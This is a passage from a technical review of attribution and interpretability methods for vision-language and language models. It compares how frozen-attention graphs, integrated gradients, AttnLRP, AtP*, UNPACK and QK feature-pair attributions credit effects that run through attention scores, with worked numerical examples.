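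In their clearest intervention, Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated Earth features they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer both changed to Earth. This is decent evidence that the chosen features can control the answer. It is weaker evidence for the graph's edges, since one could find influential features and still be wrong about how they act. The intervention changes the residual stream, so if the model recomputes attention afterwards, the new features can also change where later heads attend. Yang and colleagues ran these experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the changes by inspection.

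The six-finger case shows that it is harder to interpret something missing from a graph than something present in it. Given an image of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. The logit of "6" was no higher than those of unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The graph had a direct path from the image embeddings, through features for a hand and the number five, to the output "5". The researchers couldn't find any feature for six or for six objects, though they had found features for groups of three objects in another graph. They concluded that an image of a hand activates "five" without robust counting, and they suspected that the encoder doesn't represent the extra finger well enough.

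The route from hand to five is direct evidence for the first part. The second part rests largely on the absence of a "six" feature, which could have several other causes:

- The transcoder may never have learned such a feature, in which case the information would be in the error nodes.
- A counting feature may have been weak enough for pruning to remove it.
- Another feature may have suppressed it, and these graphs contain only active features.
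- The count may have influenced an attention score, which has no edge in the graph.

Reading the number of fingers directly from the encoder's output would be a better test of what the encoder represents.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and that the need for human labelling makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They also often saw many near-duplicate visual features, which they attribute to having a separate transcoder in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues reduce such duplication by letting each feature write to all later layers. Yang and colleagues don't discuss frozen attention as a limitation, although it matters at least as much for working out which part of an image the model used.

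### Patch scores and circuit traces

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, also studied Gemma 3 4B. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders for every layer, each with 40,960 features, keeping only the 64 most active at each position. They trained on 200 million tokens of text, then 300 million tokens of mixed image and text data.

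They compute two kinds of attribution. The first is a score for each image patch. If $m_p^{(\ell)}$ is the MLP output at patch $p$ in layer $\ell$ and $z$ is the target logit, adding up their feature contributions gives

$$S_p = \sum_{\ell}\sum_n a_n^{(\ell)} \left( d_n^{(\ell)} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial m_p^{(\ell)}} \right).$$

Each term is a feature's activation times the effect on the logit of a small step in that feature's direction. The MLP output at an image patch can only affect the logit through a later attention head. Differentiating that head's output gives one sum for the value path and one for the query-key path:

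$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial m_p} = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial m_p} \;+\; W_O \sum_j v_j\, \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial m_p} .$$

An ordinary gradient contains both sums, while a graph with frozen attention sets the second to zero. Damianos and colleagues use the ordinary gradient in their formula and mention no step that would block it at the softmax. So the patch score, as written, includes effects on where later heads attend, but like the gradients in GLIMPSE, it can miss an effect when the softmax is saturated.

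Their second kind of attribution is a circuit trace, which connects image patches to words through a chain of features. They present it as an extension of Yang and colleagues' analysis, which freezes attention, and give no separate edge formula. If they also froze attention, a patch could have a high score and still have no path to the answer in the trace. The two results shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation of each other or as measurements of the same thing.

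The researchers compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders by ranking image patches for nouns and adjectives in captions of Flickr30K photographs. They removed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches and measured the change in the word's probability and in the entropy of the model's prediction. In their examples, the transcoder's patches looked more relevant, and removing them generally lowered the probability further. But they report no average over the dataset, so we can't tell from the examples how often transcoders do better.

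If the researchers used a plain sum and the same gradients for the transcoder and the autoencoder, better patch rankings would also be weak evidence that transcoders capture the computation more faithfully. The sum $\sum_n a_n d_n$ is the reconstructed MLP output minus a constant bias, so adding up all the features at a patch gives a score that doesn't depend on how the dictionary divided that output. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same MLP outputs almost equally well, leaving on average 4.9% of the variance unexplained for the transcoder and 4.8% for the autoencoder. With a plain sum and the same gradients, the two sets of scores could differ only because of biases and reconstruction errors. The real advantage of transcoders is that they allow edges between features, which this comparison doesn't test.

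The researchers also asked whether the shape of a trace can help detect hallucinations. They took 150 of the model's answers to HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations about images. GPT-5 labeled 50 of the answers correct and 100 hallucinated. The researchers described each answer's traces with five numbers: average path depth, the number of layers spanned, the distance between the connected tokens, how evenly activation is spread over features, and the share of the largest feature. A logistic regression on these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's guessing baseline scored 0.55 by chance, which gives some idea of how noisy the results are at this sample size.

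Token distance had the most influence on the classifier, averaging 64.5 in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones. This difference could mean that hallucinated answers draw less on the image, which comes early in the sequence, or it could reflect answer length, since words later in an answer are further from the image. The classifier shows a modest statistical association and doesn't identify how any particular hallucination arose.

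### Whether few image edges mean that the image didn't matter

In a control they call false visual grounding, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?". The top-ranked patches had no clear relation to the answer, and removing them caused almost no change in the answer's probability or the entropy. The circuit traces had very few connections between image tokens and the answer. Damianos and colleagues infer that visual information plays a negligible role in these cases.

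That conclusion is plausible because adding 20 and 30 doesn't require a photograph, but the traces support it less than they seem to. In general, few edges from image tokens mean that the image contributed little *content*, given the attention weights of that run, provided that the error nodes are small and pruning hasn't removed many weak edges that matter together. The image could still have played a role.

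In the desk example, suppose the image content copied to option B affects the answer only through the keys there, which make a later head attend to the letter "B". Before pruning, the graph contains edges from the image tokens to a mug feature at option B. But this feature has no outgoing edge to the logit, because it affects the answer only through an attention score. Pruning keeps nodes according to their influence on the logit, so it removes the feature and the image tokens that feed into it, leaving an edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B". Anyone reading this graph would conclude that the model had ignored the picture, although the model might have chosen another letter if the picture had been different.

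The graph would not reveal the mistake. When a transcoder misses part of an MLP's output, the missing part appears as an error node, but there is no such node for a missing explanation of attention. The incoming edges still add up exactly, because the frozen attention weights already include the image's influence. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar case in text. They asked a model to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer in the graph. They hypothesized that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

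The false-visual-grounding control can't rule out this kind of error, because it only tests whether a method attributes a role to an irrelevant image. The traces pass that test, but an irrelevant image has zero effect along both paths, so a method that misses the query-key path gives the same correct result as one that includes it.

The ablations make it less likely that the photograph shifted attention in these questions, but they don't exclude it. The researchers removed only the patches that their own score ranked highest, and that score can miss a patch that acts through a saturated softmax. Probability is also an insensitive measure for easy questions. If the correct answer's logit is 12 above that of the only other plausible answer, and removing a patch cuts the gap to 9, the probability of the correct answer falls by only about 0.0001. Measuring the difference between the two logits,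 and replacing the whole image as well as its top-ranked patches, would make the control more sensitive.

Testing for missed effects requires a question where changing the picture is known to change the answer, mainly by changing where the heads attend. If a circuit trace for such a question had few image edges, the method would clearly have missed the cause.

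## Carrying attribution through the softmax

Researchers freeze attention in feature graphs so that the contributions add up exactly, but attribution doesn't require freezing it. Several methods trace contributions back through the softmax to the queries and keys. When an image acts by changing where a head attends, these methods differ widely in how much they attribute to the image. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

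### The terms that frozen attention deletes

Consider a head at position $i$, and write $\bar v_i = \sum_u A_{iu} v_u$ for the weighted average of the values it reads. Raising the score $s_{ij}$ increases the weight on position $j$ and takes weight from every other position:

$$\frac{\partial A_{iu}}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{iu}\,(\mathbf 1_{u=j} - A_{ij}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\, W_O\,(v_j - \bar v_i) .$$

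Raising a token's score therefore changes the head's output only to the extent that the token's value differs from the head's current attention-weighted average. If all the tokens had the same value, moving attention among them would not change the output.

The vector $x_j$ at the source position affects the head's output through its value and through its key:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{A_{ij}\, W_O W_V}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{ij}\, W_O (v_j - \bar v_i)\, \frac{q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}}}_{\text{key}} .$$

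The vector $x_i$ at the reading position also matters, because it produces the query:

$$\left.\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\text{query}} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O (v_j - \bar v_i)\, \frac{k_j^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Freezing attention keeps the value term and removes the other two. Suppose an earlier head copied content from an image token $p$ to position $i$. That token's effect through the query is the last expression multiplied by $\partial x_i / \partial x_p$. Freezing attention makes this product zero, no matter how much image content $x_i$ contains.

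### Two options and one score

In a two-option version of the desk question, a head at the last position attends to the letters "A" and "B", and full attention to either letter would add 4 to that letter's logit. The attention score is 0 for "A" and 2 for "B". The 2 comes entirely from image content in the query, which earlier layers wrote into the last position. The softmax weights are then 0.119 and 0.881, and the head gives "B" a lead of $4 \times (0.881 - 0.119) = 3.05$ logits.

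Removing the image's part of the query would make both scores 0 and both weights one half, and the lead would disappear. The image's effect through this head is therefore the whole lead, 3.05. Frozen attention attributes 3.52 to the letter "B", −0.48 to the letter "A", and nothing to the image. The two letters' values add up to the lead, apart from rounding.

Gradient times input is the simplest method that does better. It multiplies part of the input by the derivative of the output with respect to that part, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of removing it. Here the derivative of the lead with respect to the score of "B" is $8 A_A A_B = 0.84$, so the image's attribution is $2 \times 0.84 = 1.68$, a little over half its actual effect.

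If the image had added 6 to the score, the lead would be 3.98, but gradient times input would credit the image with only 0.12. The head already gives "B" 99.8% of its attention, and a slightly lower score would barely change that, so the derivative is close to zero. This effect is called saturation. In this example, the image's credit peaks at about 1.8, when the score is near 1.5, and then falls while the actual effect keeps growing. A cue that decides the answer by a wide margin can therefore get much less credit than one that barely decides it, which is a drawback in a method for finding attention shortcuts.

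Gradient times input also assigns too much credit in total, 6.41 logits for a lead of 3.05. The letters' values get 3.05, and the query and the key of "B" get 1.68 each, because the score is the product of query and key and removing either would remove all of it. Making the attributions add up to the lead requires choosing how to divide it.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Instead of one derivative at the actual input $x$, the method averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to $x$:

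$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the path in the two-option example scales only the image's part of the query, starting from zero, the score of "B" rises from 0 to 2. The lead at score $s$ is $4\tanh(s/2)$, so the derivatives along the path add up to the full 3.05. With a final score of 6, they add up to 3.98. Saturation at the end of the path does not reduce the total, because the path also passes through low scores, where the softmax is not yet saturated.

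The result depends on what else changes along the path. Suppose the baseline also sets the letters' values to zero, so the values and the score grow together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, the lead is $4\alpha\tanh(\alpha s/2)$. For a final score of 2, the image gets 1.31 and the letters get 1.74. For a score of 6, the image gets only 0.90 of the total 3.98, because the softmax has largely saturated by the time the values are large enough to matter. The total is still correct, but much of the credit for the image's effect on the choice goes to the letters.

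In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, while showing them an image that shouldn't affect the rating. For one word, "nature", they applied integrated gradients at the first decoder block of Qwen2.5-VL. Their baseline replaced the image with a black one and the user's text with padding, so both changed together along the path from the baseline to the real input. They approximated the integral with eight steps.

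People gave "nature" an average rating of 2.92. The model predicted 3 with a white image or random noise and 5 with a photograph from ImageNet or Wikimedia. The image tokens' share of the total absolute attribution was 0.2% for the white image, 4.5% for noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% for the two photographs. The share increased as expected, but this is only one word, and the explained output also changed from the logit of "3" to the logit of "5". Replacing the white image with a photograph changed the answer, yet the photograph's tokens received less than a tenth of the attribution. One possible reason is that the image acted partly through the attention scores and its effect was attributed to the text tokens, as happens with the letters in the two-option example, but the case study isn't enough to confirm this.

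The small number of steps adds another risk. Eight evenly spaced steps, with the gradient taken at the middle of each, work well when the score rises smoothly from 0 to 6, giving the correct answer of 3.98. But suppose the baseline strongly favours "A" and the difference between the two scores runs from −20 to 20. The lead changes by 8 logits, and about three quarters of that change happens within a tenth of the path. The same eight steps then give 5.65, because the nearest two fall on either side of the switch. If the difference runs from −17.5 to 22.5 instead, one step lands exactly on the switch and the result is 10.54, though the actual change is still 8. Comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ would reveal many such errors, but not those that cancel between tokens. Jiang and colleagues' description of their method doesn't mention this comparison.

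### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards one layer at a time, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. The total is meant to stay constant. This redistribution is straightforward for a linear layer but harder for attention, which multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by values.

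Ali, Schnake and colleagues avoided the problem in 2022 by treating the attention weights as constants and passing relevance only through the values. Their method, CP-LRP, keeps the total relevance constant in the two-option example but assigns none to the image, like any other method that freezes attention.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead derived rules for all three operations. Write $R(\cdot)$ for the relevance of a quantity and $O_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij} v_{jp}$ for entry $p$ of the average that the head reads. Half of the relevance of $O_{ip}$ goes to the values and half to the weights, and the relevance of a weight then passes through the softmax to its score:

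$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\, R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big( R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij} \sum_u R(A_{iu}) \Big).$$

Finally, the query and the key each receive half of the score's relevance. This split treats the two factors of a product equally, and it matches their Shapley values when the baseline is zero.

In the example, the head starts with a relevance of 3.05, which is split equally between the values and the weights. The weights' 1.52 consists of 1.76 for "B" and −0.24 for "A". The score of "B" then gets $2 \times (1.76 - 0.881 \times 1.52) = 0.84$, and the score of "A" gets nothing because that score is zero. The constant term in the linear approximation of the softmax absorbs the remaining 0.68 of the weights' relevance. The query and the key each receive half of the 0.84, so AttnLRP attributes 0.42 to the image, whose actual effect is 3.05.

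Saturation also remains a problem, because the rule uses the derivative of the softmax at the recorded scores. With a score of 6, the image gets about 0.03 of 3.98. The image's share in this example is exactly a quarter of what gradient times input gives, because the rule halves it once in the split between weights and values and again in the split between query and key.

Even so, AttnLRP did well in its own evaluation. Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and measured the area between the two curves of model confidence. On Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and integrated gradients 4.05. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP as originally proposed scored 2.53. However, AttnLRP used a different rule for the linear layers there to reduce noise,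 and CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule. Nearly all of the improvement on images therefore came from the rule for the linear layers, and very little from carrying relevance through the softmax.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later study of text classifiers, found that propagating through the softmax can make attributions worse. The study masked one token at a time in BERT and measured the change in the logit. Masking lets the attention weights change, so the measured changes include effects along the query-key path. CP-LRP ignores that path, but it still agreed with the measured changes better than AttnLRP did on short movie-review sentences, with an average correlation of 0.52 against 0.22. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets, so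 its good result in the two-option example may not carry over to a real network.

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disadvantage to its linear approximation of the softmax, which describes small changes in a score but can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a token. Replacing AttnLRP's rule in one layer at a time helped most in several middle and late layers. The two methods also differ in the equal split between weights and values, so comparing them can't fully separate the causes. The study also shows that the equal split is a problem because its result depends on how the factors are grouped. For example, $2 \times 3 \times 4$ is 24 under either grouping, but equal splitting gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12 if one multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if one multiplies 3 by 4 first.

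This is fair evidence that a poor estimate of the query-key path can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that the path is unimportant. A review's sentiment depends on words whose content points towards the answer, which favours the value path, but a drawn arrow may have little relevant content for that path to copy.

VTRACE outperformed AttnLRP, among other baselines, on a VLM, even though VTRACE treats the attention weights as fixed. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this result to show what the softmax rule contributes.

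### Recomputing the attention weights in AtP*

The saturation problem comes from approximating the softmax with a straight line. The softmax itself takes little compute, so the query-key correction in AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda, 2024) calculates it directly.

AtP* improves on attribution patching, a fast approximation to an experiment in which researchers replace one internal activation $n$ with the activation $n'$ from another input. Attribution patching estimates the effect as $(n' - n)$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $n$. When $n$ is a query or a key, that gradient passes through the softmax and can vanish. The correction computes the new attention weights $A'_{ij}$ exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after them:

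$$\Delta z \;\approx\; \sum_j \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\big(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\big).$$

In the two-option example, replacing the query with one that lacks the image content changes both weights to one half. The lead changes by 4 for each unit of weight on "B" and by −4 for each unit on "A", so the formula gives $4 \times (0.5 - 0.881) - 4 \times (0.5 - 0.119) = -3.05$. With a score of 6, it gives −3.98. Both results are exact because the lead is linear in the weights here.

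In a full model, the rest of the network is nonlinear. If the head's output affects the answer by changing the query of a later head whose softmax is saturated, the gradient $\partial z/\partial A_{ij}$ will be close to zero and the estimate will fail at that later softmax. The corrected number also applies to a whole query or key, so finding which image tokens were responsible requires a further step, such as recomputing the weights after removing only the part of the query that came from the arrow.

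### Methods with separate query, key and value paths

Two methods from 2026 send attribution down the queries and keys by explicit rules and set the share of each path in advance.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the vector that reads the chosen token's logit from the final residual stream. They carry this target vector $t$ backwards through the network, and a token's score is the inner product of its embedding with the target that arrives at the bottom. At each attention head, the target passed back is a weighted sum:

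$$g_{\text{head}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1 .$$

The value part $g_V$ treats the attention weights as fixed. The other two use the derivative of the score worked out above. With $t_i$ for the target at position $i$,

$$\delta_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)^\top W_O^\top t_i, \qquad g_{Q,i} = W_Q^\top \sum_j \delta_{ij}\, \frac{k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad g_{K,j} = W_K^\top \sum_i \delta_{ij}\, \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

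The default weights are 0.25 for queries, 0.25 for keys and 0.5 for values. In the two-option example, the image therefore gets a quarter of gradient times input, or 0.42, the same as with AttnLRP. The two match because Jantsch and colleagues take their treatment of the softmax from Achtibat and colleagues. The reduction compounds, so content that acts through one head's query and then through a later head's query gets a sixteenth of what the ordinary gradient would assign to that route.

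The tests used six text-only models. To check a ranking of input tokens, the researchers replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and in a separate run replaced everything else. They combined the two results into a score that is higher when the top tokens are both necessary and sufficient for the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Layer-wise Target Propagation scored 28.1 on factual completions, 74.8 on reading comprehension and 30.2 on movie reviews. The next-best methods, which simply used attention weights, scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. Layer-wise Target Propagation adopts its softmax rule from AttnLRP, but AttnLRP wasn't among the baselines, so the tests don't measure how much the new method adds to it.

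The comparison with exact patching is more informative. For 1,024 attention heads, on a task where the model must pick the right name, the scores correlated at 0.80 with the measured effects, and the two lists of top 20 heads overlapped by 70%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. The researchers attribute this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. The study also ranked heads and neurons with plain attribution patching, but not with the corrected AtP*. The new method took 129 seconds on the reading-comprehension data, compared with 5,371 for exact patching.

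The researchers also varied the weights. Rankings of input tokens were best with 50–70% of the weight on content (the values, and a similar path in the MLPs), while rankings of individual heads and neurons were best with about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise. So the query-key path's share was tuned on benchmarks and doesn't measure how much that path mattered for a particular answer.

The other method, UNPACK, comes from Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. It passes credit backwards without using any derivative of the softmax. A head with credit $I$ first divides it among the positions it read, according to how far each weighted value pushed in the direction $d$ of interest. It then gives a third of each position's credit to the query, a third to the key and a third to the value. Within the query's third, a component $c$ that wrote to the residual stream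 at the reading position gets credit in proportion to its part of the score:

$$I_j = I\,\frac{A_{ij}\,\langle W_O v_j, d\rangle}{D}, \qquad I^{Q}_{j}(c) = \tfrac13\, I_j\, \frac{s^{Q}_{ij}(c)}{D'}, \qquad s^{Q}_{ij}(c) = \frac{(W_Q c)^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The denominators $D$ and $D'$ are the sums of the corresponding terms. UNPACK keeps each one's magnitude at or above 0.8 times the sum of its terms' absolute values, so that credit doesn't become very large when positive and negative terms cancel.

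In the two-option example, the image gets 1.12 in credit with a score of 2 and 1.33 with a score of 6. Saturation no longer reduces the image's credit, because the rule divides the score itself, regardless of how sensitive the softmax is to that score. But because of the fixed third, the image can never get credit for the whole lead, even though the lead depends entirely on the image.

The rule can also give credit to a component that changed nothing. Suppose the image adds 2 to both scores, and only the value of "B" affects the logit of "B", by 4 at full weight. The weights are one half each with or without the image, so the image has no effect. UNPACK still gives it a third of the head's contribution of 2, or 0.67. Gradient times input correctly gives it zero. Chen and colleagues similarly found in practice that first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not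 the task was present. They interpret these components as acting like a constant bias and point out that contribution and causal effect can differ.

UNPACK's labels for the three paths seem to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Wang and colleagues had shown by patching that some heads detect the repeated name and pass this information to S-Inhibition heads. These change the queries of Name Mover heads, which copy the other name to the output. When UNPACK traced credit back from the Name Mover heads, the S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 on the query path and appeared in every trace. On the key path, their median rank was 10 and they appeared in 48% of traces. This example is text-only, but it resembles an attention shortcut because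 the second "Bob" matters largely by redirecting a later head.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each method's credit for the second "Bob" reflected this suppression, on a scale where 0 means no suppression and 1 means the repetition cancelled all the credit a name normally gets for predicting itself. CP-LRP, which freezes attention, scored 0.67, while AttnLRP scored 0.89 and UNPACK 1.09. CP-LRP probably detects some suppression because the recorded attention weights on the repeated name are already low, even though it can't credit whatever lowered them. Chen and colleagues caution that there is no correct value to compare these scores with.

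The usual perturbation test distinguished the methods much less clearly. On 300 sentences with GPT-2 small, UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049. Information Flow Routes, whose scores don't depend on which output token is being explained, scored 0.084. A method can score that well without using the target token, so the test provides little evidence about whether another method handles the query-key path correctly.

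UNPACK's estimates of how strongly one component influences another's attention had better support. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted the damage from cutting the connection, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 within layers. But cutting a component out of an attention block's input removes it from the values as well as the queries and keys, so this doesn't test the query-key path alone.

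### How much credit the image receives

In the two-option example, the image's entire effect runs through the query, which makes it possible to compare the methods with a known answer:

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual effect of removing the image's part of the query | 3.05 | 3.98 |
| Frozen attention, including CP-LRP | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1.68 | 0.12 |
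| AttnLRP | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation, default weights | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| UNPACK | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling the letters' values too | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling only the image's part of the query | 3.05 | 3.98 |
| Query-key correction from AtP* | 3.05 | 3.98 |

Only attribution methods that freeze attention give the query-key path zero attribution. Several others include the path but understate it, in some cases by a factor of more than 100 when the softmax is saturated.

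Even a correct total may not reveal an attention shortcut. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP usually end with one number per image token, which combines the token's contributions along both paths. If the arrow added 2 logits by drawing a head to "B" and its own content took 2 away, it would get a score near zero, the same as an empty patch of the desk. Layer-wise Target Propagation calculates the query, key and value parts separately but adds them before the next layer. UNPACK keeps the query, key and value labels at every step, so it could in principle report how much of an image token's credit passed through a query or a key. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only on text models, and the fixed thirds would determine much of the answer.

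## Explaining attention scores by pairs of query and key features

AttnLRP, Layer-wise Target Propagation and UNPACK all divide credit between the query and the key by a fixed rule. Researchers can avoid choosing such a rule by explaining the attention score instead of the answer, and crediting each part of the score to a pair of components, one from the query and one from the key. For the desk photograph, the pair might be "about to choose an option" at the final position and "correct answer" at option B. A list of such pairs explains why the head attended to option B, which neither a heat map nor a graph with frozen attention can do.

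### Splitting a score into pairs

Before the softmax, an attention score is bilinear. With the key side held constant, it is linear in the vector at the reading position, and the reverse is also true. Writing $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the head's combined query-key matrix,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, \Omega\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are each a sum of parts, the score is exactly the sum of the products of those parts.

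Kamath and colleagues get the parts from sparse autoencoders, which they train on the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder describes the vector at position $i$ as $x_i = \sum_m a_{im} d_m + b + \varepsilon_i$. Here $a_{im}$ is the activation of feature $m$, $d_m$ its decoder vector, $b$ a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\, a_{jn}\, d_m^\top \Omega\, d_n \;+\; \sum_m a_{im}\, d_m^\top \Omega\,(b+\varepsilon_j) \;+\; \sum_n a_{jn}\,(b+\varepsilon_i)^\top \Omega\, d_n \;+\; (b+\varepsilon_i)^\top \Omega\,(b+\varepsilon_j) .$$

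The first sum contains the feature pairs, and the other terms have a bias or an error on at least one side. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size. The calculation doesn't use the derivative of the softmax, so a saturated softmax doesn't shrink the terms. If the model normalises vectors before computing queries and keys, the researchers first treat that step as linear.

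Suppose the score for option B is 2. A multiple-choice feature at the final position has activation 2, a correct-answer feature at option B has activation 3, and the head's matrix (after scaling) weights their product by 0.25. This pair contributes $2 \times 3 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. The query-side bias paired with the correct-answer feature might add 0.3, and terms with errors the remaining 0.2. Removing either feature would remove the full 1.5, so it is reasonable to credit the pair jointly.

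### Finding the heads that matter

An explanation of a score is only useful if the head in question affected the answer. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues don't identify such heads, because each edge adds up the contributions of all of them. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute how much of each edge every head carried, which they call its head loading. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

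$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left( d_t^\top\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_s \right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s} ,$$

and each term of the sum is the loading of one head $h$. A researcher can start from an important edge, pick the heads with the largest loadings, and read the QK attributions for those heads.

This only works if the two features are one layer apart. Over longer distances, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with eight heads per layer, information can take nine routes through each layer (the heads and the residual connection), so there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, routes through ten layers, without counting the positions in between.

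Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to cut the chains: replacing the attention layers with transcoder-like units, adding autoencoder features at the output of every attention layer, and using autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer. They chose the residual stream because, with the other two, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

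The method can explain attention partly because it gives up transcoders, which provide a clearer account of the MLPs. An edge between adjacent layers now also has a part that runs through an MLP, and that part isn't linear without transcoders. The method uses gradients for that part, so an edge may hold only for the prompt at hand.

### What the pairs revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The earlier graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed only that "Sally" led to "Sally". The query and key features show that the heads carrying this edge attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required editing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention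 of all other heads was frozen, which suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending. An experiment on a single head could therefore understate the importance of its attention.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that carried the "B" features had high attention scores mainly because two query-side terms interacted with a "correct answer" feature on the key side. One was the query-side bias, and the other was a feature that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as representing that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to pick an option. This fits the experiment in which moving the "correct answer" feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

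The explanation still does not cover why 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide most of what it receives from other positions.

The banana example is closer to an attention shortcut. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from the word "banana", mostly from generic noun features. These noun features differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The clear difference is in which heads carry the input. Some heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attend from the color word to "banana" when the two match, and their output supports "Yes". Discordance heads attend when the two don't match, and their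 output supports "No". The pair of yellow and banana features raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair of red and banana features does the opposite.

To test this, the researchers edited only the query side of these heads on the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This edit gives stronger evidence than an edit to the residual stream would, because a query can affect a head's output only by changing its attention weights. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

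All of these results come from text prompts on one model. Kamath and colleagues present them as a first set of case studies and don't measure how often the method succeeds. Luger and colleagues later studied Haiku's heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples that most strongly activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have the broader function of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

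Luger and colleagues also found that accurate attributions for individual examples don't necessarily reveal the general rule a head follows. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

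In another case, a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and this information raised the score. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The identity of the attended token can therefore fail to explain why the head attended to it. This probably applies to image tokens too, since they also collect content from other positions.

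### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

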